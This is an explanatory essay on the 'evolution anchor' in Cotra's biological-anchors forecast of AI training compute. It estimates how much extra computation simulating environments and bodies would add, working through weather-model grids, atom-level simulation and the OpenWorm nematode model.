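# The computing cost of simulating an environment in which intelligence could evolve

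## What does the evolution anchor count, and what does it leave out?

Artificial evolution makes software by imitating natural selection. A programmer tests many variants of a program, copies the best ones with small random changes, discards the rest, and repeats the process. A test called the fitness function decides which variants are copied. Natural selection produced human intelligence by a process of this general kind, so some researchers have tried to work out how much computing it would take to repeat that process on a machine. Their estimates give a rough idea of how much computing human-level AI might take if engineers found no better method.

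The best-known estimates count the computation needed for the brains, but not for the world in which they evolve. Natural selection took place in an existing world, but a programmer would have to simulate one, with ground to crawl over, food to find and other animals to avoid. There is no settled figure for how much computation this would add.

The usual unit for an amount of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 seconds performs 10^17 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^17 is two orders of magnitude more than 10^15. Researchers apply the same units to brains. For a report from the funder Coefficient Giving, an investigator consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s would match the human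 brain.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, by which she means software with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says her framework treats computing as a key bottleneck to AI progress. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation where Cotra worked, called hers, with some caveats, the forecast he found most informative.

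Nobody could measure the quantity directly, so Cotra set out six hypotheses based on biology and gave each a probability of being the right guide for the algorithms of 2020. The lifetime anchor, at 5%, starts from the computation one human brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. The genome anchor, at 10%, assumes that a model needs about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. Three neural network anchors assume a model that runs at roughly ten times the brain's speed, and they extrapolate from existing networks how much data it would need. They differ in how long the model must act before its performance can be judged, which may be seconds, hours or many months, and they got 20%, 30% and 15% respectively. Their median estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The evolution anchor, which requires the most computation, got 10%. Cotra assigned the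 remaining 10% to the possibility that even this much computation would not be enough.

### How she gets to 10^41

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved. Cotra multiplies the length of that period by the brains' combined rate of computation at a typical moment.

The time since nervous systems arose is the easy part to estimate. Almost all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably arose around the time animals split from their nearest relatives, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2×10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16.

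For the computation at a typical moment she needs to know which animals do most of it, and the answer is a bit surprising. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms, are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and Cotra allows each worm 10,000 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per synapse per second. With 10^21 worms, the total is 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7×10^24, so worms and people are roughly level. People, though, have been numerous only for a moment of evolutionary time, while tiny animals have probably always been about as common as now. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

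10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The training run that used the most computation in 2019, about 10^23 FLOP, was for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. On these figures, the world's nematodes together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second.

Cotra calls this hypothesis "the one I have spent the least time thinking about", and she spreads her probabilities around 10^41 with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. She says she may have undercounted in two ways. Evolution worked on the precursors of neurons before neurons existed, and simulating the DNA of an animal with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. She makes no explicit correction for either. She also thinks engineers could beat natural selection in fairly obvious ways, such as by using smaller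 populations and cleaner fitness tests, which would be a reason to lower the estimate. She doesn't lower it, and describes this as an "easy fudge" to make up for whatever she missed.

### An earlier count of neurons

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had already made a similar calculation based on different animals. They estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of nervous system activity in one year.

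Shulman and Bostrom began with 10^19 insects and assumed that each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, which errs on the high side. They then added an order of magnitude for all other animals, from copepods to mammals, which gave 10^25 neurons alive at any moment. The computation needed per neuron depends on how much of its biology the model includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and a model that divides the neuron into many compartments adds three or four more orders of magnitude, for a top figure of about 10^10. A model that treats whole groups of neurons as units might need two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple version, or about 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS.

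The published range is in FLOPS, a measure of speed also written FLOP/s, while Cotra's 10^41 is a total amount of computation in FLOP. Multiplying the range by the computer's one-year run time, about 3×10^7 seconds, gives a comparable total of roughly 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 FLOP.

The lower end also looks like a slip. Replaying a billion years in one year means a speed-up of 10^9, so the stated inputs give:

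- Low end: 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s
- High end: 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s

The high end matches the published figure, but the low end, 10^34, is a thousand times the published 10^31. To reach 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second, and every model that Shulman and Bostrom list requires more. Perhaps they subtracted the saving for high-level models twice, but this is only a guess. Another of their remarks fits 10^34 better. They say that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap between the fastest supercomputer of the day, at 10^16 FLOP/s, and the speed required. At the rate they quote, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century adds about 15 orders of magnitude and brings that machine to roughly 10^31 FLOP/s. That is almost exactly the published low end, but well short of 10^34.

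With the correction, their total ranges from about 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 FLOP, and Cotra's 10^41 is just below that range. The near-agreement is partly luck. She multiplies 10^21 worms by 10^4 FLOP/s, they multiply 10^25 neurons by 1 FLOP/s, and both products happen to be 10^25 FLOP/s. The ten orders of magnitude above their low estimate come entirely from the choice of neuron model. So even the computation that both estimates cover is very uncertain, and any claim about the size of the missing part has to be interpreted with that uncertainty in mind.

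### The missing world

Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Shulman and Bostrom state that their analysis leaves out bodies and the virtual environment, and they note that evolution had a physically realistic world without anyone having to simulate it. They write that simulating that world with complete microphysical accuracy would take an utterly infeasible amount of computation.

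They doubt that anyone needs to simulate nature in full. They argue that a good fitness function could plausibly test an organism's competence in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain over a natural lifespan, and that many AI programs already develop in very abstract settings, such as theorem-proving or simple game tournaments. They also expect that an artificial environment built to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. They present these claims as judgements of plausibility, with no calculation behind them.

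Two critics made this point against Cotra in 2022, one of them Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report that April. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a study by Ahuja and Schmidt from a 2023 mentorship programme, credits Lin with identifying three omissions: a complex environment, the coupling between brain and world, and a space of architectures to search.

Simulating the environment takes computation, and so does coupling it to the animals' neurons. A worm's neurons fire because something touched the worm or because it smelled food. Their firing moves muscles, which changes what the worm touches and smells a moment later. To run the neurons, a simulation therefore has to include the worm's body and its surroundings.

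The evolution anchor also leaves out the problem of choosing which architectures to search. Natural selection searched over genomes, some of which happened to build brains that could scale up to human intelligence. An engineer repeating the search has to choose the set of possible designs in advance. No amount of computing will help if none of them scales, and the search may never succeed if the set is too broad. Cotra describes her baseline as natural selection starting from something like a randomly connected nerve net with dozens of cells. That gives a starting point, but Lin objects that nobody knows how to specify the range of designs such a net could evolve into. Extra FLOP for simulating physics would not solve this problem, which mainly affects whether the anchor can serve as an upper bound, an amount of computing that would surely be enough.

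Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, published that August, focused on the environment. It gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. Running AlphaGo requires computing both the network and the state of the board. Tracking a Go board takes little computation, but any simulated agent needs its environment computed too. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, argued that counting only the firing of neurons saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that one can't know which neurons should fire without computing the environment.

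Sempere did not know how big a simulated world evolution would need, so he offered a range. His low end was the video game Minecraft, which runs on about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. His high end was a whole Earth simulated as finely as scientists now simulate the atmosphere, and he pointed to a weather supercomputer that uses 6×10^16 FLOP/s for the air alone. Both figures are far below the 10^25 FLOP/s for the brains in Cotra's estimate, so adding one Minecraft or one weather model would barely change the total. The environment would add substantially to it only if the simulated world were far more detailed than a weather model, or if a great many worlds ran in parallel. Either seems quite possible for an animal under a millimetre long, since a weather model does not simulate the soil it lives in.

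### Why Cotra added nothing for the environment

Cotra considers this issue in the fourth part of her report, where she says all her anchors assume that the model will account for the overwhelming majority of the computation used in training. She reasons that for a system that works only on text, code, images, audio and video, the environment is a stream of data that takes almost no computation to serve. She adds that some abstract mathematical environments might also take very little computation yet be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. She thinks training of these kinds will probably be enough, though she is not confident.

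If transformative AI instead needs a rich simulated world, with complex physics or other creatures, she is less sure but still expects the model to take most of the computing. She bases this on video games, where she understands the computing that runs the agents to be "currently in the same ballpark as the computation used to run the game engine". Those agents were far from perfect play, so larger models could keep improving in the same games, and she sees no reason for the computing needs of environments to grow faster than those of agents. When other characters must be intelligent too, copies of the same model can play them.

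The comparison with game engines shows only rough parity. The claim that models dominate rests on her expectation about which side will grow. How fairly parity described simulated training varies a good deal among real simulators.

The assumption that the environment takes little compute compared with the agent is hardest to defend for the evolution anchor, which includes the most animals. It fits the neural network anchors best because they are based on training much like today's, and as a network grows while its game stays the same, the game's share of the compute shrinks. But Cotra's average ancestor is a worm running on 10^4 FLOP/s. A game engine doesn't need less compute when the player is a worm, so if each worm needed anything like its own Minecraft, the engine would use far more compute than the brain. Cotra's defenders can answer that a rerun of evolution might consist of very simple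 games played for an enormously long time, and nothing in her report rules that out. That answer assumes that simple games are enough for intelligence to evolve.

Cotra's probabilities do not account for the difference either. Her 10% for "none of the above" is the chance that none of the anchors' computing estimates would be enough "even given access to the requisite data and environments". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that she focused mostly on when the computation would be affordable and that data and environments might be separate bottlenecks.

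### The environment ratio

It helps to write the bill out in full. Let neural compute be the operations that run the simulated brains, and environment compute the operations that run everything else, including bodies, senses, terrain and weather. Then:

total cost = neural compute + environment compute

environment ratio = environment compute ÷ neural compute

so that total cost = neural compute × (1 + environment ratio)

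Under this division, the DNA that Cotra worried about counts as environment compute because it is outside the nervous system, even though it is inside the animal.

Misha Yagudin, who also reviewed Sempere's post, suggested a scale for how large the ratio would have to be to matter. The middle column applies it to Cotra's 10^41.

| Environment ratio | Total cost (FLOP) | Yagudin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
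| 0.1 | 1.1×10^41 | Within the model's precision |
| 1 | 2×10^41 | Concerning |
| 10 | 1.1×10^42 | A mistake |
| 10^10 | 10^51 | A disaster |

The middle of this scale is rather strict. A ratio of 1 raises the total by a third of an order of magnitude and a ratio of 10 raises it by one, while Cotra's distribution spans about five. A factor of ten would be a real accounting error but would hardly change the forecast, whereas a factor of 10^10 would change it a great deal. Sempere thought most readers should adjust their views only slightly, by between 0.1% and 10%, and more if they had relied heavily on this anchor.

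The ratio also determines how much computation is available for each animal's body and its share of the environment. Cotra allots 10^4 FLOP/s to each worm's brain, so a ratio of 0.1 leaves 1,000 FLOP/s for the worm's body and surroundings, and a ratio of 10 leaves 100,000. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to extend Sempere's point and work out how much computation the environment would need, but found it hard to make progress.

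## What would it cost to simulate the whole Earth?

Several people have estimated the computation needed to simulate the whole Earth, and their figures range from 5×10^27 to 10^70 FLOP. The whole Earth is the easiest environment to define, though simulating all of it would be a wasteful way to rerun evolution. The estimates differ mostly because they include different amounts of detail, and partly because of arithmetic errors.

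All the totals below cover Cotra's 10^16 seconds of simulated time, which is about 320 million years or 1.16×10^11 days. The computer may take much more or much less time than that to run the simulation, so the relevant figure is the number of operations it performs per simulated day.

### A video game and a weather model

Sempere's figure of 5×10^11 FLOP/s for Minecraft is the sum of the peak speeds of the processor (38 billion FLOP/s) and graphics card (467 billion FLOP/s) recommended to players. The game runs in real time, so 10^16 seconds of it would take 5×10^27 FLOP, the total that Ahuja and Schmidt give. This is an upper bound, since it assumes that the hardware always runs at peak speed. It also covers only part of Minecraft's map, which is larger than the Earth, because the game updates only the region around a player.

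Ahuja and Schmidt based their estimate for a whole planet on AFES, a model of the global atmosphere that ran on Japan's Earth Simulator, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2002. They multiplied the machine's peak speed, 4.1×10^13 FLOP/s, by 10^16 seconds and got 4×10^29 FLOP.

That is too high for two reasons. The machine never ran at its peak speed, and it did not need a day to simulate a day. Ahuja and Schmidt mention both points and say that the true requirement would be lower, but they leave the total as it is. Their own footnote contains what is needed to correct it. It gives the run time for one simulated day as 1,518 seconds, or about 25 minutes. Ohfuchi, in *Global Atmospheric Simulations with the T1279L96 Resolution*, reports that the model averaged 23.93 trillion FLOP/s over a one-day simulation, 58.4% of the peak. The product is about 3.6×10^16 FLOP per simulated day, which Ahuja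 and Schmidt round to 4×10^16. Then:

4×10^16 FLOP per day × 1.16×10^11 days ≈ 5×10^27 FLOP

So the published figure is almost a hundred times too high. The corrected figure equals the one for Minecraft, although it covers the atmosphere of an entire planet rather than the surroundings of a single player. Minecraft's blocks are a metre wide, while the atmosphere model includes nothing smaller than 10 kilometres. Each total is about a twenty-trillionth of Cotra's 10^41.

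### Why finer grids cost so much

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, stores a few numbers for each, such as wind, temperature and moisture, and advances the whole atmosphere one short time step at a time. *10-km Mesh Meso-scale Resolving Simulations of the Global Atmosphere* (Ohfuchi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2004) describes the AFES version used for these runs. Its grid points were about 10 kilometres apart, it had 96 layers, and each step covered about 15 seconds of simulated time. That makes roughly 500 million cells and 5,760 steps per simulated day, with something like 10,000 operations per cell per step.

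Suppose someone halves the distance between grid points. The map now has four times as many columns of air. The steps must also become half as long, because of a rule called the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy condition: roughly, a gust or a wave must not cross more than one cell in a single step, or the calculation becomes unstable. Four times the columns and twice the steps make eight times the work. In general, a grid k times finer takes about k^3 times the work, or k^4 if the layers become k times thinner as well. (A neural network trained on weather records can take much longer steps, but it learns its predictions from data that somebody already has.)

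The k^3 rule works well in practice. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen et al., 2025) describes two versions of the ICON model with the same number of layers, one with a 10-kilometre grid and one with a 1.25-kilometre grid, which is eight times finer. The finer version has 64 times as many columns, and its time step for the atmosphere is 10 seconds instead of 75, so it needs about 480 times as much work, close to the 512 times (8^3) that the rule predicts.

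To check whether the work per cell becomes less efficient as the problem grows, they also made both the grid and the number of chips 64 times larger while holding the time step fixed. The system kept about 90% of its efficiency. They themselves use the cubic rule to compare models that ran at different resolutions. For instance, the American atmosphere model SCREAM simulated 458 days per day of computing with a 3.25-kilometre grid on most of the supercomputer Frontier. By the rule, it would have simulated about 26 days per day at 1.25 kilometres.

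### Where the planet costs as much as the brains

Simulating the atmosphere on a 10-kilometre grid takes 5×10^27 FLOP. The grid would have to be fine enough to multiply that by 2×10^13 to reach 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's figure for brains. This calculation is an extrapolation from these figures and does not appear in any of the papers.

- If only the horizontal grid becomes finer, k^3 = 2×10^13, so k is about 27,000 and the grid spacing is about 0.4 metres.
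- If the layers become thinner by the same factor, k^4 = 2×10^13, so k is about 2,100 and the spacing is about 5 metres.

Both versions have oddly shaped cells. In the first, most layers are about 500 metres thick, so most cells would be tall columns less than half a metre wide. In the second, most cells would be about 25 centimetres thick and 5 metres across. A more sensible design would make the cells about as tall as they are wide. It would reach 10^41 FLOP with cells of about 2 metres and a time step of about 3 milliseconds.

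Near that point the computation required changes quickly with cell size, because halving the width of a cubic cell multiplies the work by 16. With cells about 4 metres wide, the environment ratio is 0.1, so simulating the atmosphere would hardly change Cotra's total. The ratio rises to 10 with cells a little over 1 metre wide. At about 7 millimetres it reaches 10^10, Yagudin's disaster, and the atmosphere would take far more computation than everything in Cotra's total.

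The extrapolation covers more than three orders of magnitude in length, and AFES itself could not be used at metre scale. Ohfuchi and colleagues explain that it assumes that air pressure at each height balances the weight of the air above, an approximation that starts to fail at a grid spacing of about 10 kilometres. AFES also relies on the Legendre transform, which converts between grid points and wave patterns. The computation this takes at each time step grows with the cube of the resolution, while the number of columns grows only with the square. At 10 kilometres, the transform already took up the largest share of the run time, though less than 60%. Simulating the planet at metre scale would need a model built in another way, so AFES provides only the starting point for the estimate.

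### A check against the best recent model

ICON is a better guide to how much computing such a model would need, because it does not use the pressure approximation and runs at a much finer scale. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *ICON team receives international recognition for groundbreaking achievements in high-performance computing* (2025), its 1.25-kilometre simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. The simulation includes the oceans, sea ice, soil, vegetation and the carbon cycle as well as the air. It simulated 145.7 days per day of computing on 20,480 chips of the German supercomputer JUPITER, and 91.8 days on 8,192 chips of the Swiss supercomputer Alps.

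Klocke and colleagues don't give a count of operations, but we can estimate an upper limit from the Alps run. The full machine has 10,752 chips and reaches 4.35×10^17 FLOP/s on LINPACK, a standard linear algebra test on which supercomputers do very well, so the 8,192 chips in the run would reach about 3.3×10^17 FLOP/s. The run simulated 91.8 days per day, so each simulated day took 941 seconds. That gives at most 3×10^20 FLOP per simulated day, and at most 4×10^31 FLOP for 10^16 simulated seconds.

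The AFES figure and the cubic rule predict about 2.5×10^30 FLOP at this resolution, so the ceiling is about 15 times higher. Klocke and colleagues say that ICON mostly moves data between memory and processor and does comparatively little arithmetic, so its real operation count should be well below what LINPACK achieves. ICON also simulates much more of the planet than AFES did.

Taking the ceiling at face value barely changes the conclusion. Starting from 4×10^31 FLOP at 1.25 kilometres, the computation needed reaches 10^41 FLOP at a spacing of about 0.9 metres under the k^3 rule and about 5 metres under the k^4 rule. The crossover is in nearly the same place for two models built more than twenty years apart, on very different machines. Neither group measured anything close to that spacing. The finest global atmosphere simulation that Klocke and colleagues mention, a run of the Japanese model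 NICAM on half of the supercomputer Fugaku, used a 220-metre grid, which is still about a hundred times coarser.

Simulating the world below the atmosphere takes additional computing, as Sempere warned, but much less than the atmosphere itself. Water moves more slowly than air, so ICON's ocean needs a time step only once a minute, while its atmosphere needs one every 10 seconds. Klocke and colleagues ran the ocean on general-purpose processors that would otherwise have sat mostly idle beside the graphics chips, and they describe it as essentially free. The ocean matters for simulating evolution because the first animals lived in the sea.

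The harder problem may be time. Each step of a simulation depends on the one before, so adding chips helps only while every chip has enough cells to work on. Klocke and colleagues found that the speed of the 10-kilometre version had already begun to level off at 512 chips. They put the practical limit for their graphics chips at about 3,192 simulated days per day, with a very coarse 40-kilometre grid. At that speed, replaying the 600 million years since nervous systems arose would take about 190,000 years. At the speed of the 1.25-kilometre run on JUPITER, it would take about 4 million years. A total in FLOP doesn't capture this, because it is the same whether the 10^41 operations run one after another or side by side. Cotra's brains would have a similar problem, though small brains in small worlds could presumably be simulated much faster than the weather.

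### What would still be missing

Even a simulation of the Earth's weather at 2-metre resolution would be a poor environment for an animal such as a worm. ICON represents soil as five layers under each patch of land, and vegetation as up to 11 broad plant types with stores of carbon. It represents phytoplankton, the drifting organisms that feed much of the sea, as a concentration in the water. These simplifications work well for studying climate, but the model has no individual leaves to eat or predators to escape, and nothing in it could evolve.

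Many nematodes are a millimetre long or less. Repeating the calculation with 1-millimetre cells gives roughly 10^54 FLOP for the atmosphere. Such a fine resolution would be wasteful, because hardly any of the cells would be near an animal, but the figure gives an idea of the computation needed to simulate the whole planet at the scale on which most of its animals live. It still leaves out the biology, which would require adding bodies, food and microbes, each with its own rules.

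### Atom by atom

The largest published figure comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger meanderingmoose. The post argues that counting only the brain's computation makes sense for a person's learning, which changes the brain, but not for evolution, which changes DNA. A neuron firing matters to natural selection only through its effect on survival, and the same is true of a heartbeat or a change in the weather, so on this view there is no reason to count neurons and leave out the rest. Since DNA is a molecule, the blogger proposes simulating everything at the level of molecules.

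The estimate allows 10^28 atoms for each person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. Each atom gets one calculation per second. The post gives the total number of atoms as 10^40 and the final cost as 10^70, but its own factors give something else:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 = 10^44 atoms

10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt use 10^60 and call the post's 10^70 a probable typo. It may be more than a typo, because the post also says its result is about 10^30 times Cotra's, which fits 10^70 and not 10^60. With 10^60, the ratio is 10^19. That is still hopelessly large, so the correction doesn't change the blogger's conclusion that nobody could reach transformative AI this way on present kinds of computer.

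Ahuja and Schmidt also object that the factor of 10^6 seems arbitrary, and a rough check supports them. The atmosphere weighs about 5×10^18 kilograms, or about 10^44 molecules, so the factor's allowance for all other life and the entire environment is about enough for the air alone. The oceans contain several hundred times as many atoms as the atmosphere.

The weakest number, though, is the single operation per atom per second. The blogger says that it is probably a serious underestimate, and Ahuja and Schmidt agree. The usual way to simulate moving atoms is molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each one a tiny distance, and starts again. The fastest vibrations of chemical bonds take about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so the program needs steps of about 1 femtosecond to follow them. That is 10^15 steps for each simulated second.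 At every step an atom pushes and pulls on dozens or hundreds of neighbours, which takes hundreds of operations even with simple force laws and often thousands. With round textbook values, and only 100 operations per atom per step, the total becomes:

10^44 atoms × 10^16 seconds × 10^15 steps per second × 100 FLOP = 10^77 FLOP

This estimate is probably still too low. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the computing required can grow faster than the number of atoms, because every atom affects every other. This is a serious problem for methods that calculate the behaviour of electrons from quantum mechanics. Ordinary molecular dynamics avoids most of it by approximating the effects of distant atoms, as the estimate above assumes.

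| Simulated world | FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Environment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, around one player | 5×10^27 | 5×10^-14 |
| Atmosphere, 10 km grid | 5×10^27 | 5×10^-14 |
| Air, oceans and land, 1.25 km grid | at most 4×10^31 | at most 4×10^-10 |
| Atmosphere, 2 m cells | 10^41 | 1 |
| Atmosphere, 1 mm cells | 10^54 | 10^13 |
| 10^44 atoms, 1 FLOP per atom per second | 10^60 | 10^19 |
| 10^44 atoms, molecular dynamics | 10^77 | 10^36 |

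It's hard to see why anyone would need the last two rows. The blogger's argument establishes that natural selection worked through molecules, but a simulation need not compute everything the molecules did. A programmer who wants random mutations can get them by flipping bits in a file, which takes almost no computation. Ahuja and Schmidt similarly distinguish what evolution actually took from what people would need to repeat it with modern methods, and they remark that most of the critics blur the two. The blogger acknowledges this gap, assumes for the sake of argument that molecules are the right level, and allows that cells or quantum states might be the right one instead. The blogger also says there is little reason to expect that AI developers will ever run into the bound.

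### Computing only what someone observes

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom considered how much detail a simulated world needs. He thought that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was plainly infeasible without radically new physics, and unnecessary for his purpose, which was a simulated human history whose inhabitants could not tell that anything was wrong. The simulator could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. If somebody looked through a microscope, the simulator could fill in the details. It would know when to do so because it would be tracking people's brains, and it could edit their memories of any error that slipped through. Under these conditions, Bostrom expected simulating brains to take most of the computing, which is close to what Cotra assumes.

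It is harder to leave out detail safely when simulating evolution than when simulating human experience. Bostrom's simulation has to convince the people in it, and the simulator can check whether they notice anything wrong. Evolution also depends on things that animals don't notice. A worm can die of an infection it never sensed, and natural selection will favour worms that resist it. To leave out a detail safely, the programmer has to know that it won't affect which animals survive over hundreds of millions of years, including species that don't exist yet. If the programmer guesses wrong, no observer will reveal the mistake, and evolution will take a different course, perhaps one that never leads to intelligence.

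Still, a simulation could leave out much of the Earth. No animal has lived in the mantle, and very few have used the stratosphere. Minecraft already saves computing in the way Bostrom describes, by updating only what is near a player. A programmer who did the same for every animal would simulate only the surroundings near animals. The computing required would then depend on the number of animals and the detail each one needs, and hardly at all on the size of the planet.

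## What does it cost to give each animal a body and surroundings?

A simulated animal needs some things of its own, such as muscles, a gut and the few grains of soil it touches. Other things, such as the weather, it shares with every animal on the planet. A program can compute the weather once for all of them, but it has to compute each body separately. So the bill has one part that grows with the population and one that doesn't:

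total cost = time × [animals × (brain + body and senses) + shared world]

Time means simulated seconds, and animals means the number alive at a typical moment. The other terms are in FLOP per simulated second, written FLOP/s below. "Body and senses" includes the surroundings that matter to one animal only. Dividing everything outside the brains by the cost of the brains gives:

environment ratio = (body and senses ÷ brain) + shared world ÷ (animals × brain)

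With Cotra's numbers, simulating the shared world adds little computation per animal unless that world is extremely detailed. The 1.25-kilometre climate model would need at most 4×10^15 FLOP/s to simulate the air, oceans and land of the whole planet. Divided among 10^21 worms, that is four millionths of an operation per second for each worm.

The body term doesn't shrink in this way, because it doesn't depend on the population. If a worm's body takes ten times as much computing as its brain, the ratio is at least 10, whether the simulation has a thousand worms or 10^21. Simulating fewer worms, one way Cotra mentions to reduce computing, lowers the total but doesn't change the body term, because it cuts the computing for brains and bodies in the same proportion.

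### A graphics card for every patch of ground

A commenter who replied to Sempere's post tried to show that the environment would fit within Cotra's figure. The brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, so the commenter allowed another 4×10^24 for the environment and called it a rounding error. It raises the total by 40%, or about a seventh of an order of magnitude. The Earth's surface covers 5×10^14 square metres, so the budget works out as:

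4×10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5×10^14 m² = 8×10^9 FLOP/s per square metre

8×10^9 FLOP/s × 100 m² = 8×10^11 FLOP/s per 10-by-10-metre patch

The commenter rounded this to 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card, and thought it would probably be enough for very detailed physics. It would run about one and a half copies of Minecraft per patch, by Sempere's figure for the game. The commenter also suggested ways to get more from the same computing power, such as simulating a planet a tenth the size of the Earth with more habitable land, or moving computing power to wherever the creatures are. If that weren't enough, the computing power could be increased a thousandfold without changing the forecast much, because Cotra's estimate is uncertain by more than that.

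The budget looks much smaller once we count the animals in each patch. There are 5×10^12 patches, so 10^21 worms come to 200 million per patch. Each worm's share is 4,000 FLOP/s, less than half of what Cotra allows for its brain. The commenter saw this problem too, and gave the share as 10,000. Giving every worm its own graphics card, even a slow one that runs at 10^11 FLOP/s, would add seven orders of magnitude:

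10^21 worms × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^48 FLOP

The commenter considered that only slightly higher than Cotra's estimate. It is 1.4 of her standard deviations above her central figure, so it falls within the range she takes seriously, but an environment ratio of 10^7 is far higher than what Yagudin called a mistake.

The commenter doubted that worms matter much and preferred one graphics card for each human-sized creature. With ten billion creatures, each card could run at about 4×10^14 FLOP/s, which the commenter expected to give nearly photorealistic graphics. But the total of 4×10^24 FLOP/s is small only compared with the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra allows for the brains of worms, so the comparison includes worms' brains but not their bodies or surroundings.

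If the simulation left out the worms, the brains of ten billion large animals, at, say, 10^12 FLOP/s each, would need only 10^22 FLOP/s, and their surroundings would take 400 times as much. The total, about 4×10^40 FLOP, would still be below Cotra's 10^41. But nearly all of it would go to simulating the environment, and the simulation would have to begin with animals that already had large brains.

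### Borders, empty land and memory

Sempere was not sure that the world could be divided into patches so neatly. Animals and objects move between patches, so neighbouring computers have to keep exchanging information. He wondered whether a series of separate rooms would be easier. Weather models have the same problem, but ICON lost little efficiency to it when spread over many more chips. A simulation full of moving animals might lose more, but exchanging information across borders seems more likely to increase the total computation by a fraction than by several orders of magnitude.

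He accepted that a program could save computing on empty areas, but worried about keeping the world consistent. If the program stops updating an empty meadow, the grass stops growing and carcasses stop rotting until an animal comes back. The program could then catch up with one rough calculation, but the rules would differ between places with and without animals, and natural selection might favour animals that exploit the difference. The program would also need memory to store the state of every place it isn't updating. For worms, the saving would be modest anyway, because with an average of 200 million per patch, not much fertile ground would be empty.

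Sempere's larger worry was how long the simulation would take to run, which is a separate matter from the number of operations.

Another participant pointed out that the computing needed for brains and for bodies may not fall at the same rate. Cotra expects better algorithms to reduce the computing that training requires, at a rate based on progress in machine learning. Nobody has shown that physics simulation improves as quickly. If better algorithms cut the computing for brains by a factor of 100 and did nothing for bodies, the body term in the environment ratio would rise by a factor of 100. This participant thought that the first commenter's estimate depended heavily on this difference in rates. The first commenter found the point plausible but did not think it undermined Cotra's report, and replied that the computing needed to rerun evolution could also fall faster than expected. The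 first commenter later acknowledged that the environment might add six orders of magnitude.

### What a simulated worm takes

None of these budgets starts from a simulated animal. The best-known attempt to build one is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that models *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe its two main programs in *OpenWorm*. One, c302, simulates the neurons and the muscle cells they control. The other, Sibernetic, turns the muscle signals into forces and computes how the body moves through liquid or gel. In 2018 the signals went only from c302 to Sibernetic, so the simulated worm could move but could not sense its body or surroundings.

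Sibernetic represents the worm and what it touches as about 100,000 particles, according to the design document *DD001* (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026). About 50,000 make up the fluid inside the body, 40,000 the elastic body wall and 10,000 the surfaces in the environment. Springs connect the particles of the body wall, and a muscle contracts when the program stiffens its springs. At every step, the program calculates the forces between neighbouring particles, then adjusts the pressures three to seven times to keep the fluid's density constant. Each step covers 20 microseconds, so a simulated second takes 50,000 steps. The model swims at 1.76 to 1.83 undulations per second, close to the average of 1.74 for real worms.

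Palyanov and Khayrulin do not count operations, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that each particle has 30 neighbours, that each neighbour takes 20 operations, and that the program goes through them all five times per step:

100,000 particles × 30 × 20 × 5 = 3×10^8 FLOP per step

3×10^8 FLOP × 50,000 steps = 1.5×10^13 FLOP per simulated second

This estimate for the body could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it is about a billion times the 10^4 FLOP/s that Cotra allows for the worm's brain. At 10^4 FLOP/s, the brain performs one operation for every five physics steps of 20 microseconds each.

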